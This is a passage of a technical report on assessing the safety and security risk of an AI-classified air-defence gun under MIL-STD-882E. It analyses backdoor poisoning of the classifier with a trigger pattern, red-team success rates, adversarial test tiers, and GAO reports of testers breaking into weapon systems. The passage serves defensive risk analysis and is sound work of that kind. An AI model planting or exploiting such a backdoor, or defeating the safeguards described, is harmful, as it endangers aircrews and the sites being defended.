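If q is the chance that a gun meets one such attacked track in its life, the total probability of the mishap is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.025q.

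| q | From the attack | Total | Probability level | Risk level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | Remote | Serious |
| 0.2% | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | Remote | Serious |
| 1% | 0.00025 | 0.0003 | Remote | Serious |
| 4% | 0.001 | 0.00105 | Occasional | High |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.01005 | Probable | High |
| 100% | 0.025 | 0.02505 | Probable | High |

When q is above 0.2%, the attack contributes more to the risk than all ordinary errors together. At 4%, the attack alone makes the mishap Occasional and the risk High. If ordinary errors are counted as well, the risk becomes High at 3.8%. Raising q further doesn't change the risk level, so two intelligence analysts who put q at 10% and 90% would assign the same one.

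The mixed causes in the fault tree need a separate check. If the enemy poisons only the classifier and the other two safeguards fail by chance, the probability for one attacked track is only 0.5 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁶. But if the trigger were something that every helicopter carries, the poisoned classifier would be wrong on half of all 5,000 tracks, and the total over the gun's life would again be 0.025. The crew would surely notice that many errors, but they might miss 50 spread over many years, which would still add 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as ordinary errors.

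If 40 guns each meet one attacked track, the expected number of helicopters shot down is 40 × 0.025 = 1. Ordinary errors would cause an expected 0.002 mishaps over the service lives of all 40 guns.

With an average loss of one helicopter across the 40 sites, the chance of losing at least one would be about 64% if the outcomes were independent. But the guns share a classifier, so the backdoor may well work on all of them or none. If there is a 50% chance that it works on all of them and otherwise it works on none, the average is still one helicopter, but the chance of losing any falls to about 44%, and the average loss if the backdoor works is two. A rating for one gun doesn't show the chance of a loss across all the sites or the average loss if the backdoor works.

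### What a red team's success rate measures

Security testers, often called a red team, might report that they fooled the classifier in 10 of 20 attempts. Using 50% as the probability of a mishap would be wrong in several ways.

The testers measured only one of the three failures that case 1 needs. Including the IFF check and the operator lowers the figure from 0.5 to 0.025, which still assumes an attack. The testers were paid to make their 20 attempts, so their report contains no evidence about q.

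The testers' success rate also depends on how they worked. They may have had the model's files, which the enemy might never obtain, or they may have had two weeks when the enemy has two years. Testers usually try many ideas and then count attempts with the best one. Twenty attempts is also a small sample. Even if each attempt was a fair trial, 10 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the testers had failed all 20 times, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

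Testing the complete gun avoids the problem of multiplying separate results, but takes far more attempts. If the conditional mishap probability were 0.025, testers would have about a 36% chance of seeing no wrong shots in 40 simulated attacks, and might then conclude that the gun was safe.

A success rate is still good evidence for one factor in the calculation. Bryant also suggests that analysts predict a range for the success rate before the test, then compare the result with it. A single comparison proves little, but several would show whether the analysts' estimates deserve any trust. The prediction has to be numerical, because a measured rate can't be checked against a rating such as "moderate".

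### Assuming that the attack happens

The simplest way to enter an attack in the matrix is to set q to 100%. The mishap in case 1 then has a probability of 0.025, so it is Probable and the risk is High. This is reasonable for a weapon, which is built for use against enemies. Engineers also cannot control whether the enemy attacks, but they can make the attack less likely to succeed.

Almost any workable attack on a lethal system will come out as High. An official may then have to accept a dozen High risks without knowing how likely each one is, or may keep a useful gun away from a site under threat from drones.

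Safeguards can still lower the risk rating. If engineers cut the conditional mishap probability from 0.025 to below 0.001, the risk drops to Serious even when the attack is certain. Assuming a certain attack therefore suits a program that can't get an intelligence estimate. It is also right for an event in which the attack is certain, such as a trial where testers attack a live gun. The Department allows a separate risk assessment for a single event.

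### Using attack-feasibility ratings

Car makers rate how feasible an attack is instead of estimating q. ISO/SAE 21434, their cybersecurity standard, includes three example methods for doing this. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the point values for the most detailed one, which adds up points for what the attacker needs. A total of up to 13 points means High feasibility, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low, and 25 or more Very low. *SoK* (2024), a study of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, uses the same method.

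It might rate the poisoning of the gun's classifier as follows, with invented scores for the first enemy to try the attack and for a later one who follows a published method.

| Factor | Range of points | First enemy | Later enemy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time needed | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | 3 | 0 |
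| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 30 (Very low) | 11 (High) |

The rating jumps between the two columns even though the gun is the same. Breier and Hou found this kind of jump in attacks on car hardware, where the same attack could receive any of the four ratings, depending on who attacked and how much information was already public. The scales also vary between sources. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17. With 10 points, the first enemy's total would be 23, and the rating would be Low instead of Very low.

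The other two methods have the opposite weakness. One uses only the attack vector, and rates every attack that requires physical access as Very low. The other multiplies four scores for how exploitable a weakness is. Breier and Hou show that the result can't exceed 0.91 for an attack that requires physical access, and anything up to 1.05 counts as Very low. Bribing someone to load a poisoned classifier by hand would therefore get the lowest rating, however easy it was. It is also unclear what vector a painted pattern has, since the enemy never touches the gun.

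The attacker's knowledge can greatly affect a feasibility rating. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes a simulated attack that fed a lane-keeping system false readings of the car's position. The attack was built from recordings of normal network traffic, without any design data, and pushed the car out of its lane for about nine seconds. Its feasibility was rated High. An attack that used confidential design data had similar effects but was rated Low, because it scored 13 points more and a higher score means lower feasibility.

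The ratings also leave out whether anyone would notice the attack. In the simulation, none of the seven monitors raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time during the new attack, compared with 66% to 100% for cruder ones. Yet the usual risk calculation gave the new attack and four of the cruder ones the same maximum value. For the gun, an alarm would give the operator a reason to refuse consent, which could save the crew.

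More fundamentally, an attack's feasibility doesn't measure how often it will happen. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) describes attack potential as the minimum effort a successful attack takes. Security engineers then read low effort as high likelihood, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies* does explicitly. But likelihood also depends on what the attacker gains. A state may spend years on a hard attack that gets an enemy's helicopters shot down, while nobody carries out an easy attack that gains them nothing. A program would also have to invent its own conversion from High feasibility to a probability level such as Occasional.

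Defenders of these ratings can reply that engineers can at least assess effort, and that ranking attacks by effort helps testers decide where to begin. That is a fair reason to use the ratings for planning tests, but even there a single number may not be enough. Breier and Hou cite earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value can't express the attacker's effort. They also propose giving a design no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does, and a program could apply the same rule to the gun's conditional mishap probability.

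### Keeping a separate matrix for attacks

Analysts can also leave attacks out of the safety matrix and rate them in a separate matrix. Braband recommends separating safety and security as far as possible. He describes a German railway standard that starts from the attackers a system must withstand. Analysts score a realistic attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and use the scores to look up a security level, which determines the protection required. They can lower the level by one step if, for example, the attacker would have to come to the site or would be easy to trace.

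The main attraction of this approach is that it doesn't involve estimating how often attacks happen. It works less well for a weapon, because the realistic attacker is often a state with extensive resources and know-how. Nearly every part of the gun would start at level 4, so the ratings would hardly distinguish between parts.

A separate matrix also splits the risk of one mishap between two records. The official who accepts the safety risk would see a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a risk level of Serious, although an attack with a q of only 1% would add five times that probability. A program can reduce this problem by putting both ratings in the same entry of the hazard tracking system and having the official accept the risk at the higher level. But the program can't drop the standard's matrix, because the Department requires any replacement to come from the standard's own tables and to have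 formal approval. Separate matrices make the most sense when secrecy rules prevent the official from seeing the intelligence that q depends on.

### Reporting a range and its break-even point

The fourth option suits the gun best. Engineers calculate the break-even point, the value of q at which the risk level changes (here 4%), and intelligence analysts give a range for q. The official then needs to know only whether the range is below 4%, above it, or includes it.

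Subjective probabilities are hard to use when lives are at stake and a safety authority has to approve the result, as Braband would object. But the other ratings also depend on them implicitly. An official who accepts case 1 as Serious is in effect assuming that q is under 4%, and leaving attacks out amounts to setting q to zero.

A probability also doesn't have to be a measured rate. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a framework in which analysts use probability to express their own uncertainty about quantities such as the number of future attacks and the share that succeed. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) suggests using probability for sensitivity analysis, or to decide how much confidence a system needs, instead of as a direct measure of risk. Calculating a break-even point is a form of sensitivity analysis.

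A single probability can look much more reliable than it is. Yamaguchi and Aoki's attack tree for a road sign classifier produced an attack probability of 5.39 × 10⁻⁵. They measured the classifier's error rates on 50 test images but assigned many of the other inputs themselves. For example, they multiplied the error rate by 0.9 if the attack method came in a standard software library and by 0.7 if it didn't. They called this weight a frequency, although it represents how easy the method is to use. Engineers can use such a tree to compare designs, but they should not enter its result in the standard's matrix as if it were based on counted attacks.

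The conditional mishap probability needs a range for the same reason. Suppose the classifier's figure lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the IFF check's between 0.2 and 0.8, and the operator's between 0.03 and 0.3. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.0018 and multiplying the high ends gives 0.168, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 56% down to 0.6%. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because all three figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Bryant asks experts for ranges they are 90% sure of and combines them by simulation. He reports that, after training, about 85% of people can give ranges that contain the true value about 90% of the time, but says his method still needs testing on real, complex systems.

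If the range remains this wide, the program's staff will learn more from testing how the IFF check and the operator perform under attack than from arguing about the enemy's plans.

If the analysts put q between 1% and 10%, and the conditional mishap probability is 0.025, the total lies between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and about 2.6 × 10⁻³, so the risk ranges from Serious to High. The standard requires a single code, and the program should enter 1C, which is High. Reed and McEvilley treat insufficient confidence as a risk in itself, and the lower rating would hide that risk. The record for case 1 could then read as follows.

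| | Ordinary errors | Ordinary errors and the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional mishap probability | Does not apply | 0.025 |
| Chance of an attacked track in the gun's life (q) | Does not apply | 1% to 10% |
| Mishap probability over the gun's life | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Break-even point for High | Does not apply | q of about 4% |
| Risk assessment code and level | 1D, Serious | 1C, High |

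The analysts should give their range before anyone tells them the break-even point. Otherwise, a program manager who wants the risk to be Serious has a reason to ask whether 10% could be 3%. The record should also state the deployment and date the range applies to, since a q estimated for peacetime will be far too low once the gun is defending a site in a war.

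## Using software control categories and level of rigor instead of probability

Engineers can also rate the classifier without estimating q. Section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E requires a different method for software, because the Department of Defense says software risk assessment "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". Its reasons apply even without an enemy. Most software is written for one application, so it has no history of failures to count, and engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would a bearing's.

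Engineers use functional hazard analysis to find the functions that matter for safety. They assign each function a software control category, a five-level rating of how much control the software has over hazardous hardware and what can intervene. The category and the severity of the mishap together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5. This index sets the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and test tasks the program must carry out. These steps are mandatory, but a program can get formal approval to use tailored tables.

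This depends heavily on whether the safeguards are independent, not on whether an enemy plans to attack, and engineers can investigate that independence by studying the gun.

### The five software control categories

Categories 2 and 3 each have two descriptions, one for software that controls hardware and one for software that informs people.

| Software control category | What the software does | What can intervene |
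| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous (1) | Controls hardware that could cause harm | Nothing can detect the problem and safely step in before the mishap |
| Semi-autonomous (2) | Controls hardware that could cause harm | Independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and step in |
| Semi-autonomous (2) | Displays safety information that an operator must act on immediately | Nothing else prevents the mishap if the software fails or is late |
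| Redundant fault tolerant (3) | Issues commands that an operator or other control entity has to complete | Redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition |
| Redundant fault tolerant (3) | Produces safety-critical information for critical decisions | Several redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition |
| Influential (4) | Produces safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions | The operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap |
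| No safety impact (5) | Neither controls such hardware nor provides or carries safety information | Nothing needs to |

Notes in the Department of Defense's table narrow some of these categories. Category 1 includes complex software with parallel processors, several interfaces and time-critical functions. The note on commands in category 3 assumes that safety information comes from redundant sources and that the safeguards can respond in time. An operator with three seconds to decide might not be able to respond in time.

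Engineers should also reassess the category of older software that becomes part of a larger group of systems. If several gun trucks began to share their labels over a network, for example, one wrong label could reach all of them, and an attacker would have a new way in.

### From the category to the required tasks

The next table gives the software criticality index for each combination of control category and severity.

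| Software control category | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This table looks like the risk matrix but doesn't measure risk. An index of 1 means that the program has to put the most work into analysing and testing a design, not that the design is unacceptable. Risk levels apply when a program leaves some of that work undone.

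| Index | Required tasks | Risk level if the tasks are unspecified or incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety-specific testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, and in-depth safety-specific testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety-specific testing | Medium |
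| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the software as not safety-related | None |

If tasks are incomplete, the program manager has to decide whether to pay for them or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an official can accept the risk at the level shown. The manager has to document the decision.

### Case 1 with and without independent safeguards

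In case 1, the classifier produces information for a critical decision but doesn't fire the gun. The IFF check and the operator can each stop a wrong shot. If both are independent of the classifier, the classifier belongs in category 3, and because the mishap is Catastrophic, the index is 2.

But if one break-in to the truck's computer could change the label and suppress the IFF reply, the IFF check is not independent of the classifier, and the operator is the only independent check left. Category 3 requires several independent mechanisms, so the classifier moves to category 2 and the index becomes 1. The program now has to analyse the code as well, and unfinished tasks count as a High risk instead of a Serious one.

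| | IFF check is independent | One break-in defeats the classifier and the IFF check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software control category | 3 | 2 |
| Software criticality index | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis required | Requirements, architecture and design | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Risk level if tasks are incomplete | Serious | High |

The second column depends on an interpretation of the standard, because the Department's table doesn't specify whether safeguards must be independent under attack. The argument for it is good, though. Engineers want independent safeguards so that one cause can't defeat all of them, and a break-in is a single cause, just as a power surge is.

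A program can make it a rule to lower the category only if a single action, such as one break-in or one bribed supplier, could defeat both safeguards. Otherwise, safety engineers might object that no weapon would ever qualify for category 3, because a determined enemy can defeat any two safeguards given enough time. Poisoning the classifier and jamming the IFF query are separate actions, so the classifier would stay in category 3. This leaves a gap, because one enemy could do both on the same night, but the conditional mishap probability already includes that attack.

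The operator may not be fully independent either. If he would consent to engaging almost anything the display labels a hostile drone, the classifier arguably belongs in category 1. For a Catastrophic mishap the index is 1 in both categories, so engineers don't need to settle which category applies.

In case 2, the classifier fits the second description of category 2 even without an attacker, because the operator has to act on the label at once and nothing else stops the drone if the label is missing. The index is 1 if someone at the site could die and 2 if the worst outcome is the loss of a $2M radar with nobody nearby. The tables are therefore stricter about missed drones than about wrong shots, as long as the program counts missed drones as hazards.

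A program can assign separate indices to the requirement not to label helicopters as drones and the requirement to label drones correctly, and then test each to a different depth. But it can't analyse only part of a model's code, so if either requirement has an index of 1, the code analysis applies to the whole classifier.

### Rating a defect by the safeguards that remain

Finishing the tasks doesn't remove the risk, because they may reveal defects. In Appendix B, which is non-mandatory guidance, the Department of Defense gives example criteria for rating these defects. The criteria apply to a defect that occurs in normal or "credible off-nominal" operations or tests. They are mostly based on how many interlocks (devices that block an action unless some condition is met) and human actions can still prevent a mishap.

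| Risk level | Criteria for a software defect |
| --- | --- |
| High | Can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, or leaves no independent working interlock to prevent one |
| Serious | Can lead directly to a Marginal or Negligible mishap, or leaves only one independent interlock or human action to prevent a Catastrophic or Critical one |
| Medium | Influences a Marginal or Negligible mishap and reduces the system to a single point of failure, or leaves two independent interlocks or human actions to prevent a Catastrophic or Critical one |
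| Low | Influences a Catastrophic mishap but leaves three independent interlocks or human actions, or contributes to a Marginal or Negligible mishap but leaves two |
| Low | Degrades a safety-critical function without meeting the criteria above, or concerns a requirement that would harm safety but that the code implements safely |

In case 1, an accidental wrong label leaves two independent safeguards, the IFF check and the operator, so the risk is Medium. If an attacker breaks in and also suppresses the IFF reply, only the operator is left and the risk is Serious. A literal reading could make it High, because the High criterion mentions interlocks but not human actions. If the attacker also sends the operator a false warning of a drone attack, no independent safeguard is left and the risk is High.

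The risk matrix rated ordinary errors Serious, while these criteria rated them Medium. One reason is that the criteria count safeguards without considering how good they are. An operator who wrongly consents 20% of the time counts as much as one who does so 1% of the time. The criteria are still useful for attacks, because they show how quickly the risk rises as one enemy action removes more safeguards. But they don't replace the risk assessment code, so the record for case 1 should keep 1C.

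### Code analysis and trained models

The Department of Defense refers programs to a joint software safety handbook and a NATO guide for instructions on these tasks. The armed services' software safety authorities also have a joint 2017 guide on carrying out the standard's software tasks. According to *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), the 2017 guide calls for code-level analysis, such as modified condition/decision coverage, for index 1.

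To achieve this coverage, testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the gun's code blocks firing if the target returns a friendly reply or if the barrel points towards a village. Testers would need one test in which only the reply blocks the shot and another in which only the direction does. This demanding test of ordinary code could catch a dangerous mistake.

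Code coverage reveals very little about a classifier. The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions to cover, and what the network has learned is in its parameters. A test with a handful of pictures could execute every line without showing whether the classifier recognises helicopters in haze.

Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that existing methods can't analyse a trained model, and that testing every possible input would take far too long even for small systems. If they are right, a program could probably never complete the level of rigor tasks required for a learned component with an index of 1, and the component's contribution to risk would stay High regardless of the program's effort.

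Their answer is to give the learned component less control. For a Catastrophic hazard, category 3 is the safest category available to software that controls hardware or provides safety-critical information. It moves the software from index 1 to index 2, which doesn't require code analysis. This is good design advice, but it gives programs a strong incentive to claim that their safeguards are independent. If a security tester shows that one break-in defeats two of them, the program returns to index 1 and must do a code analysis that it can't complete. Even at index 2, the program still has to analyse the classifier's architecture and design, which even its developers may not fully understand.

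Another reply is that code analysis was always meant to cover more than the network. Engineers can analyse the code that collects training pictures, trains the classifier, checks the finished file and loads it onto the truck. All of this is ordinary software, and much of it is where an attacker would plant a poisoned model. Code analysis is therefore worth including in a joint safety and security analysis, even though it won't explain why the classifier mislabels a helicopter.

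Testers can also measure the classifier's behaviour directly. NASA's software engineering handbook treats evaluation as a main assurance activity for AI. Plans made before deployment should define success criteria, benchmarks and probabilistic acceptance thresholds, and monitoring should continue in use. The slides for *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) support the same approach by comparing a learned component to a trained operator, who is expected to succeed with some stated likelihood rather than every time.

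However, thresholds bring back the probabilities that section 4.4 was meant to avoid. Average performance on test images also doesn't show how the model will perform against an enemy who looks for the images it handles worst. A program can't just replace code analysis with more evaluation, because Appendix B advises that tailored tables should meet or exceed the standard's tasks.

The best course for the gun is probably to analyse the surrounding code, test the classifier statistically and under attack, and record as incomplete the part of the code analysis that nobody can do. An official would then have to accept a High risk, but the record would be accurate.

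### Rigor tasks written for AI

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees the safety of Navy weapons, funded work on tasks that suit learned components better. Nagy and Sivapragasam developed their recommendations using an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. They would normally have treated theft of a package as a security issue, but included it as a safety concern so that they could study the image-recognition network used to avoid thieves. This is close to a joint analysis of safety and security, although they didn't call it one.

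They found that engineers can assign severity, control category and index to a learned function in the usual way. What they add comes mostly afterwards:

1. Engineers check whether the function needs special treatment. It gets one point if developers built it from approximations such as simulated data, and one if they built it from a sample of all possible cases. One point is enough, so the gun's classifier qualifies.
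2. They ask whether ordinary code could do the job instead.
3. They document whether a person or conventional technology can check the function. If not, they record its weaknesses, where its training data came from and whether outsiders will review them.
4. They describe the hazards in a table like the one for ordinary software.
5. They ask what would happen if data reaching the function were corrupted, and whether the training data prepare it for that.
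6. They check whether the training data match the inputs that the function will receive in use.

The fifth step is the most useful for analysing attacks. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask whether developers can find or create enough examples of corrupted data, and whether those examples resemble real corrupted data. They don't distinguish accidental from deliberate corruption. A faulty cable on the gun's camera might corrupt pictures in ways that developers can imitate, but an enemy will try to send something the developers didn't think of.

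Nagy later organised the work into fourteen level-of-rigor tasks. Green lists five stages at which they apply: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task is a set of questions that help developers judge how safe and reliable the function is, and the degree of confidence a program needs determines which tasks it carries out. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) applies between four and nine tasks at each stage, for a total of 32 applications, so many tasks are repeated. The first nine tasks go into an AI development plan that a contractor can be required to deliver.

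The tasks still need a rule that connects them to severity and control. The Air Force's draft of MIL-STD-882F was meant to provide one by combining an AI criticality index with an AI criticality matrix, but the index was unfinished, and Green reports that the matrix and the AI level of rigor were too. Updates under discussion in August 2023 included rigor tasks for AI, an improved functional hazard analysis and a plan for managing safety data. Until a new edition appears, a program can write Nagy's tasks into its contract alongside the standard's own.

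### Security criticality levels

The defence industry has proposed using the same tables for security. *A Path Towards Cyber Resilient and Secure Systems* (2016), a white paper from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), responded to security specialists' use of incompatible risk scales. One set of guidance had three levels and another had five, so program managers couldn't easily compare the specialists' recommendations.

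NDIA borrowed the safety standard's approach because it was mature and widely accepted. NDIA summarised the method as "Control x Severity = Level of Rigor" and largely replaced "safety" with "security" in the tables. Software at security level 1 needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth security-specific testing. Skipping these tasks adds to a program's security risk. NDIA also put mission losses next to the standard's severity categories, so a total loss of mission capability is rated as severely as a death.

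For the gun, engineers could then give each function a safety index and a security level on the same scale and apply the stricter of the two. The classifier's role in defending an empty site might get a low safety priority but a high security one, because the mission would fail if the drone got through.

Even with one word changed, the categories still measure how much the software controls, not how easily an attacker can reach it. A program on the truck's computer that only stores maintenance records has no safety impact and, on a literal reading, no security impact either, so it needs no tests. But an attacker might break in through that program and then change labels. Engineers should therefore check what else an attacker could reach from the software before assigning it category 5. NDIA described its ideas as notional and planned to discuss them with the government.

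### Adversarial tests for each index

The Department of Defense suggests tasks such as out-of-bounds, interface, regression and independent testing, but none that attack a learned component. A program could add such tests by analogy. In the proposal below, each row includes the tests in the rows above it.

| Index | Added adversarial tests | Closest existing task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Testers run a fixed set of published attacks on stored sensor data | Limited regression testing |
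| 3 | Testers design attacks for this classifier with query access only, and try the successful ones with real objects | Out-of-bounds testing |
| 2 | Testers get the model files and training records, search for backdoors, and attack the classifier and the IFF check together | Failure modes and effects testing, interface testing |
| 1 | A separate team attacks the complete gun with trained operators, and repeats every test after each change | Independent testing, 100% regression testing |

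Index 5 requires no tests apart from the check on what an attacker could reach. Testers have to run the combined attack on the classifier and the IFF check early, because its result helps determine whether the index is 2 or 1. If they wait until the design is finished, they may discover too late that the program should have been working to the stricter index.

Completing a test does not require passing it. A classifier could fail against half the attacks, and the program could still truthfully record the task as complete and avoid the automatic High or Serious rating. The program then has to enter the failures as causal factors in the hazard tracking system, where engineers rate them and look for safeguards.

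Passing a test provides evidence only about attacks like the ones the testers tried. If 300 fair attempts at one kind of attack all fail, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%, but they learn nothing about an attack that someone invents next year. A search for backdoors provides even weaker evidence, because testers can try 10,000 painted patterns and miss the one the enemy chose.

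Passing the tests at index 4 shows that the classifier resists published attacks, which is a low standard for a weapon that may face a state adversary. Passing at index 1 shows that skilled testers with the model files failed to cause a wrong shot in the time they had.

A passing test result also applies to only one version of the model. When programmers change a few lines of ordinary code, testers can often rerun just the tests that those lines affect. Retraining can change every parameter in the classifier, so testers can't safely skip any of the tests.

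## Resolving disagreements between safety and security rankings

Adversarial tests on the gun will produce findings, and the program team then has to decide which to deal with first. Safety engineers and security testers may rank the findings differently even if they agree on every fact about the gun.

### Five items ranked by each group

Suppose each group ranks the same five items, with 1 as the most urgent. The rankings are invented but based on how each group usually works.

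| Item | Safety rank | Safety engineers' reason | Security rank | Security testers' reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The gun engages a friendly helicopter | 2 | The crew would die, but three things have to go wrong | 5 | An enemy would have to defeat three separate things |
| The gun misses a hostile drone | 1 | People could die after a single failure | 3 | A painted pattern is cheap, but hides only the drones that carry it |
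| Someone alters the training data | 4 | It could cause wrong labels, but nobody knows how often | 1 | An enemy could influence the classifier in every gun |
| Someone steals the model file | 5 | The theft hurts nobody | 2 | An enemy could rehearse attacks in private |
| False tracks tire the operator | 3 | He is the last safeguard against a wrong shot | 4 | They are a nuisance and give the enemy no control over the gun |

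Five items make ten pairs, and the two groups put only three of those pairs in the same order.

The trouble arises partly because the list mixes mishaps with their causes. Altered training data can lead the gun to shoot at a helicopter, so it makes little sense to rank one against the other.

The groups disagree about the stolen model because safety engineers count only deaths, injuries and damage as losses, while testers also count lost information. The theft matters for safety only because it makes other attacks more likely to succeed, so it belongs in the entry for the missed drone as a contributing factor.

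Safety engineers and security testers mean different things by likelihood when they rank training data poisoning, and neither group estimates the chance that someone will poison this particular classifier. The safety engineers rank it low because they find no record of such tampering, while the testers treat "possible" as "likely".

A lack of recorded attacks is also weak evidence that none took place. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a US Government Accountability Office report, describes testers who attacked a weapon system by rebooting it. The operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

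For the helicopter, the groups differ in how they combine risks and in how much access they assume an attacker has. Safety engineers multiply the chances of three failures. Security staff tend to look for the weakest part, and the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) requires them to rate a system's risk by the most severe threat to any single component. The testers ranked the helicopter last because they pictured an enemy who would have to alter someone else's aircraft. They would probably have ranked it higher if they had pictured an enemy with a bribed supplier and a backdoor.

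The safety engineers are more worried than the testers about false tracks, and some evidence supports them. In one test that GAO reviewed, a weapon's intrusion detection system correctly flagged the test team, but the operators had stopped paying attention because its warning was always red. A gun operator who sees false drones all night may also start to dismiss real ones, or consent without looking.

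### Scoring a weakness instead of a mishap

Security testers often cite a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in these disagreements. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains this public method. Analysts score a weakness from 0 to 10, based on how hard it is to exploit and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the affected system would lose.

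Suppose one flaw in the truck's computer lets anyone with an ordinary login read the model file, and another lets them change it. Both get a base score of 5.5 under CVSS version 3.1, because the formula gives a total loss of confidentiality the same weight as a total loss of integrity. But the second flaw could get a helicopter crew killed, while the first lets someone copy the classifier.

The score also depends on what access testers assume the attacker has. Both flaws' scores drop to 4.3 if the attacker needs physical access to the computer and rise to 6.5 if he can reach it over a network. Two testers who assume different access will therefore score the same flaw differently, although the possible harm is the same.

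FIRST tells users that CVSS measures severity, not risk. CVSS severity also differs from severity in MIL-STD-882E, because it describes effects on a computer system rather than on people. Version 4.0, from 2023, lets analysts record that a flaw could lead to injuries, but the base score leaves this out. The labels are also confusing, because "Critical" is the highest band in CVSS but the second-highest severity category in MIL-STD-882E. A painted drone exploits no software flaw, so CVSS has no sensible score for it.

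CVSS is still useful for deciding which software flaws to patch first, but a program shouldn't convert a CVSS score into a severity category or a probability level.

### Faults in risk matrices

The safety engineers' matrix also has problems. In the standard's example figures, the Remote probability level is so wide that two Catastrophic risks can both be rated Serious even though one is almost a thousand times as likely as the other.

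A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one mishap would destroy $10M of equipment and has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ over the gun's life. It is Catastrophic and Remote, so the risk is Serious, but the expected loss is $20. Another mishap would destroy $9M of equipment with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁴. It is Critical and Remote, so the risk is Medium, but the expected loss is $8,100, or 405 times as much.

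The best-known general criticism of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). When severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Cox also pointed out that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to interpret the categories themselves.

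The 10% figure applies to random pairs, and a program's hazards aren't random. Cox's argument is still a good reason not to treat a difference of one risk level as meaningful until someone has looked at the numbers behind it.

Security ratings aren't very stable either. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, who scored some common types of vulnerability inconsistently. When 59 of these users rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings than before. The study covered ordinary software, but testers have even less practice with attacks on classifiers, so their ratings are unlikely to be more consistent.

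A program can check whether the two groups really disagree, with little extra work, by having each group rate the same items twice, a few weeks apart. If the testers' two rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from the safety engineers' ranking, the groups may not really disagree.

### Officials who discounted test results

GAO's 2018 report contains the best-documented dispute over test results. GAO reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and met officials from nine weapons programs. In one test, two testers broke into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Many program officials, including some whose systems nobody had tested, still believed their systems were secure and pointed to the security controls they had applied.

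Some officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic. Officials from one program complained that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Those from another said that the testers had asked for details of the design. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra access makes up for the testers' limits on time and money, which an enemy doesn't have. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years on it.

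The testers' reply is mostly convincing, especially since the tests tended to imitate only basic to moderate threats. But the officials were right that a success rate achieved with the design documents doesn't apply to an enemy who has never seen them. The two sides were arguing about what access to assume an attacker has, and testers can settle that by describing in their report exactly what access they had.

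GAO warns that its findings from the nine programs can't be generalised, and it doesn't report what the programs' safety engineers thought. The findings show that such disputes happen, but not how common they are or whether safety engineers take part in them.

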